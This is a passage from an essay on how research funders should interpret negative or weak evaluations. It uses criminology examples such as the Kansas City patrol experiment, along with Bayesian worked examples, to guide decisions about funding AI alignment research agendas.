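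### Equal scrutiny

Sherman and Strang were replying to Manuel Eisner, a criminologist who had proposed checks for bias among people who evaluate their own programs. They objected that his checks covered only bias toward success. Independent evaluators may want to bring down a popular program, or expect a negative result to get more attention. Sherman and Strang therefore proposed a "two-tailed" test that also covers bias against success, such as failing to report statistical power or reading too much into a small trial.

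Sherman and Strang's main example is a 1974 experiment in Kansas City that compared different levels of police patrol in 15 areas. It became famous for finding that patrols had no effect on crime. The differences in robbery were large, but with only 15 areas they were not statistically significant. In 1995, a trial in 110 locations found that patrols did reduce crime. Sherman and Strang blame the first evaluation, and they are right that it could not support such a sweeping conclusion. But the later trial also concentrated police in small places where crime was common. Because the treatment changed along with the evaluation, comparing the two trials can't show how much the first one missed.

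A funder that repeats only the evaluations that come out negative will end up with too many positive verdicts. Suppose 1,000 agendas, of which 300 work, go through an evaluation with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of these, 150 that work and 35 that don't get positive verdicts. If the funder gives every agenda with a negative verdict a second, independent evaluation, another 75 that work and 33 that don't will pass. The number of agendas that don't work but have a positive verdict nearly doubles, from 35 to 68.

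Favorable estimates also deserve some shrinking. Brown describes statistical models that begin from the Iron Law's assumption of an average effect of zero, which pulls implausibly large estimates down. In the simplest version:

adjusted estimate = estimate × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + standard error²)

If the true effects of agendas typically vary by 5 points around zero and the standard error is also 5 points, the formula shrinks an observed gain of 14 points to 14 × 25 ÷ 50, or 7 points. It also shrinks an observed loss of 14 points to a loss of 7.

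### Changing one thing at a time

The Kansas City comparison would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had changed only the evaluation. When someone improves only the evaluation or only the implementation, the result should depend on which kind of failure occurred.

| What went wrong | Improve only the evaluation | Improve only the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Theory failure | Still no effect, measured more reliably | Still no effect |
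| Implementation failure | Still no effect, because nobody has tried the idea properly | An effect appears |
| Missed progress | An effect appears in work already done | Usually still no reported effect |
| Illusory progress | The reported effect shrinks or disappears | The false gain remains |
| Poor implementation and an evaluation that misses success | Still no effect | Usually still no reported effect |

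Improving the evaluation first usually makes sense, because rescoring old answers costs much less than repeating two years of research. If an effect appears, the funder has its answer. If it doesn't, the theory or the implementation may be at fault, and the next step is to improve the implementation.

The first and last rows have the same predicted results, so an agenda can fail after each repair is made separately and still be sound. To tell these cases apart, the funder has to make both repairs together. That is expensive, and a defender can always ask for it, so it is worth paying for only if there is separate evidence of both faults. For example, records might show that the checkers reviewed only one answer in fifty, and a positive control might show that the test does not register warnings.

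The word "usually" in the table allows for evaluations that are merely weak. A test with too few questions might miss a 7-point gain but detect the 14-point gain that a better implementation would produce.

### How much each new excuse costs

A working agenda has an even chance of failing an evaluation with 50% power, so bad luck is a reasonable explanation for one negative result. That explanation becomes less reasonable with each further negative result. Suppose 1,000 agendas, of which 300 work, each go through three independent evaluations with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. About 38 of the 300 will fail all three (300 × 0.5³), and so will about 600 of the other 700 (700 × 0.95³). An agenda with three negative results therefore has about a 6% chance of working, down from 30%.

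The evaluations may not be independent, as with the three studies that relied mainly on the same sparse autoencoders. If a shared flaw makes the second and third results repeat the first, all three count as one result, and the agenda still has about an 18% chance.

Most cases fall in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all three evaluations share a flaw that makes every agenda fail, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability of three negative results is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³ = 30% for an agenda that works and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95³ = 89% for one that doesn't. These results would lower a prior 30% chance that the agenda works to about 13%. Ten negative results would lower it only to about 11%, but if the ten were fully independent, it would fall below 0.1%. At that point, more runs of the same test add almost no information, and the funder should pay for a different kind of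 test.

Counting verdicts can also mislead badly when the estimates are mostly in the same direction. If we treated each of the seven British trials as a negative verdict from a trial with 50% power, a 30% chance that the program works would fall to about 0.5%, even though the seven estimates together are evidence that it works. A funder should pool the estimates if it has them and count verdicts only if it doesn't.

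Even after three failures, a positive result from a good repaired evaluation can make an agenda much more likely to work. If the evaluation has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result raises the chance that the agenda works from 6% to about 50%. But suppose the team tries five repairs and the funder accepts the agenda if any of them gives a positive result. An agenda that doesn't work then has a 23% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁵), so passing raises the chance that the agenda works from 6% to at most 22%. The team should therefore report every repair it tried.

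### When nobody can afford a better evaluation

Before paying for more research, a funder should consider whether the money would be better spent on a test. Suppose the next stage of an agenda costs $2 million and would be worth $5 million to the funder if the agenda works and nothing if it doesn't. With a 30% chance of success, the expected value is $1.5 million, so the funder should decline.

Suppose that a better test has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, and that the funder pays for the research only after a positive result. The agenda has a 27% chance of both working and passing, and a 30.5% chance of passing whether or not it works. The expected gain is 0.27 × $5 million − 0.305 × $2 million, or $740,000. The test is worth buying at any price below that, even though funding the research without it had an expected loss.

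Sometimes no adequate test is available at a reasonable price. Rossi thought funders should stop demanding impact assessments from organizations that could not do them properly, and instead encourage those organizations to keep better track of what they deliver and what happens afterward. Similarly, an alignment funder could ask a small team for records of what it built and who used it, instead of a benchmark result too imprecise to interpret.

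If the test of a research agenda was uninformative, the verdict on the agenda should be "unknown". A funder that gave it a 30% chance before the test should still give it 30% afterward. The funder can still support the work because it is cheap or nobody else is trying the idea, but it should write down that reason. Otherwise someone reading the file two years later may take the renewal as evidence that the first grant succeeded.

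Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail*, an essay on social policy, argues that funders should consider reinvesting in programs after a null result so that their leaders can use the findings to improve them. That is sensible if the evaluation showed what to improve. If the evaluation was too weak to show anything, a second grant with the same evaluation will probably end in the same uncertainty, so the funder and the team should agree on what has to change before a second grant, such as a cheaper way to check answers.

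The team can also save its trained models, the untrained versions and all their answers, so that alignment researchers can run the old models on tests invented later. Evaluators of a job-training program don't have this option, because they can't go back and measure something they forgot to ask the trainees about in 1975.
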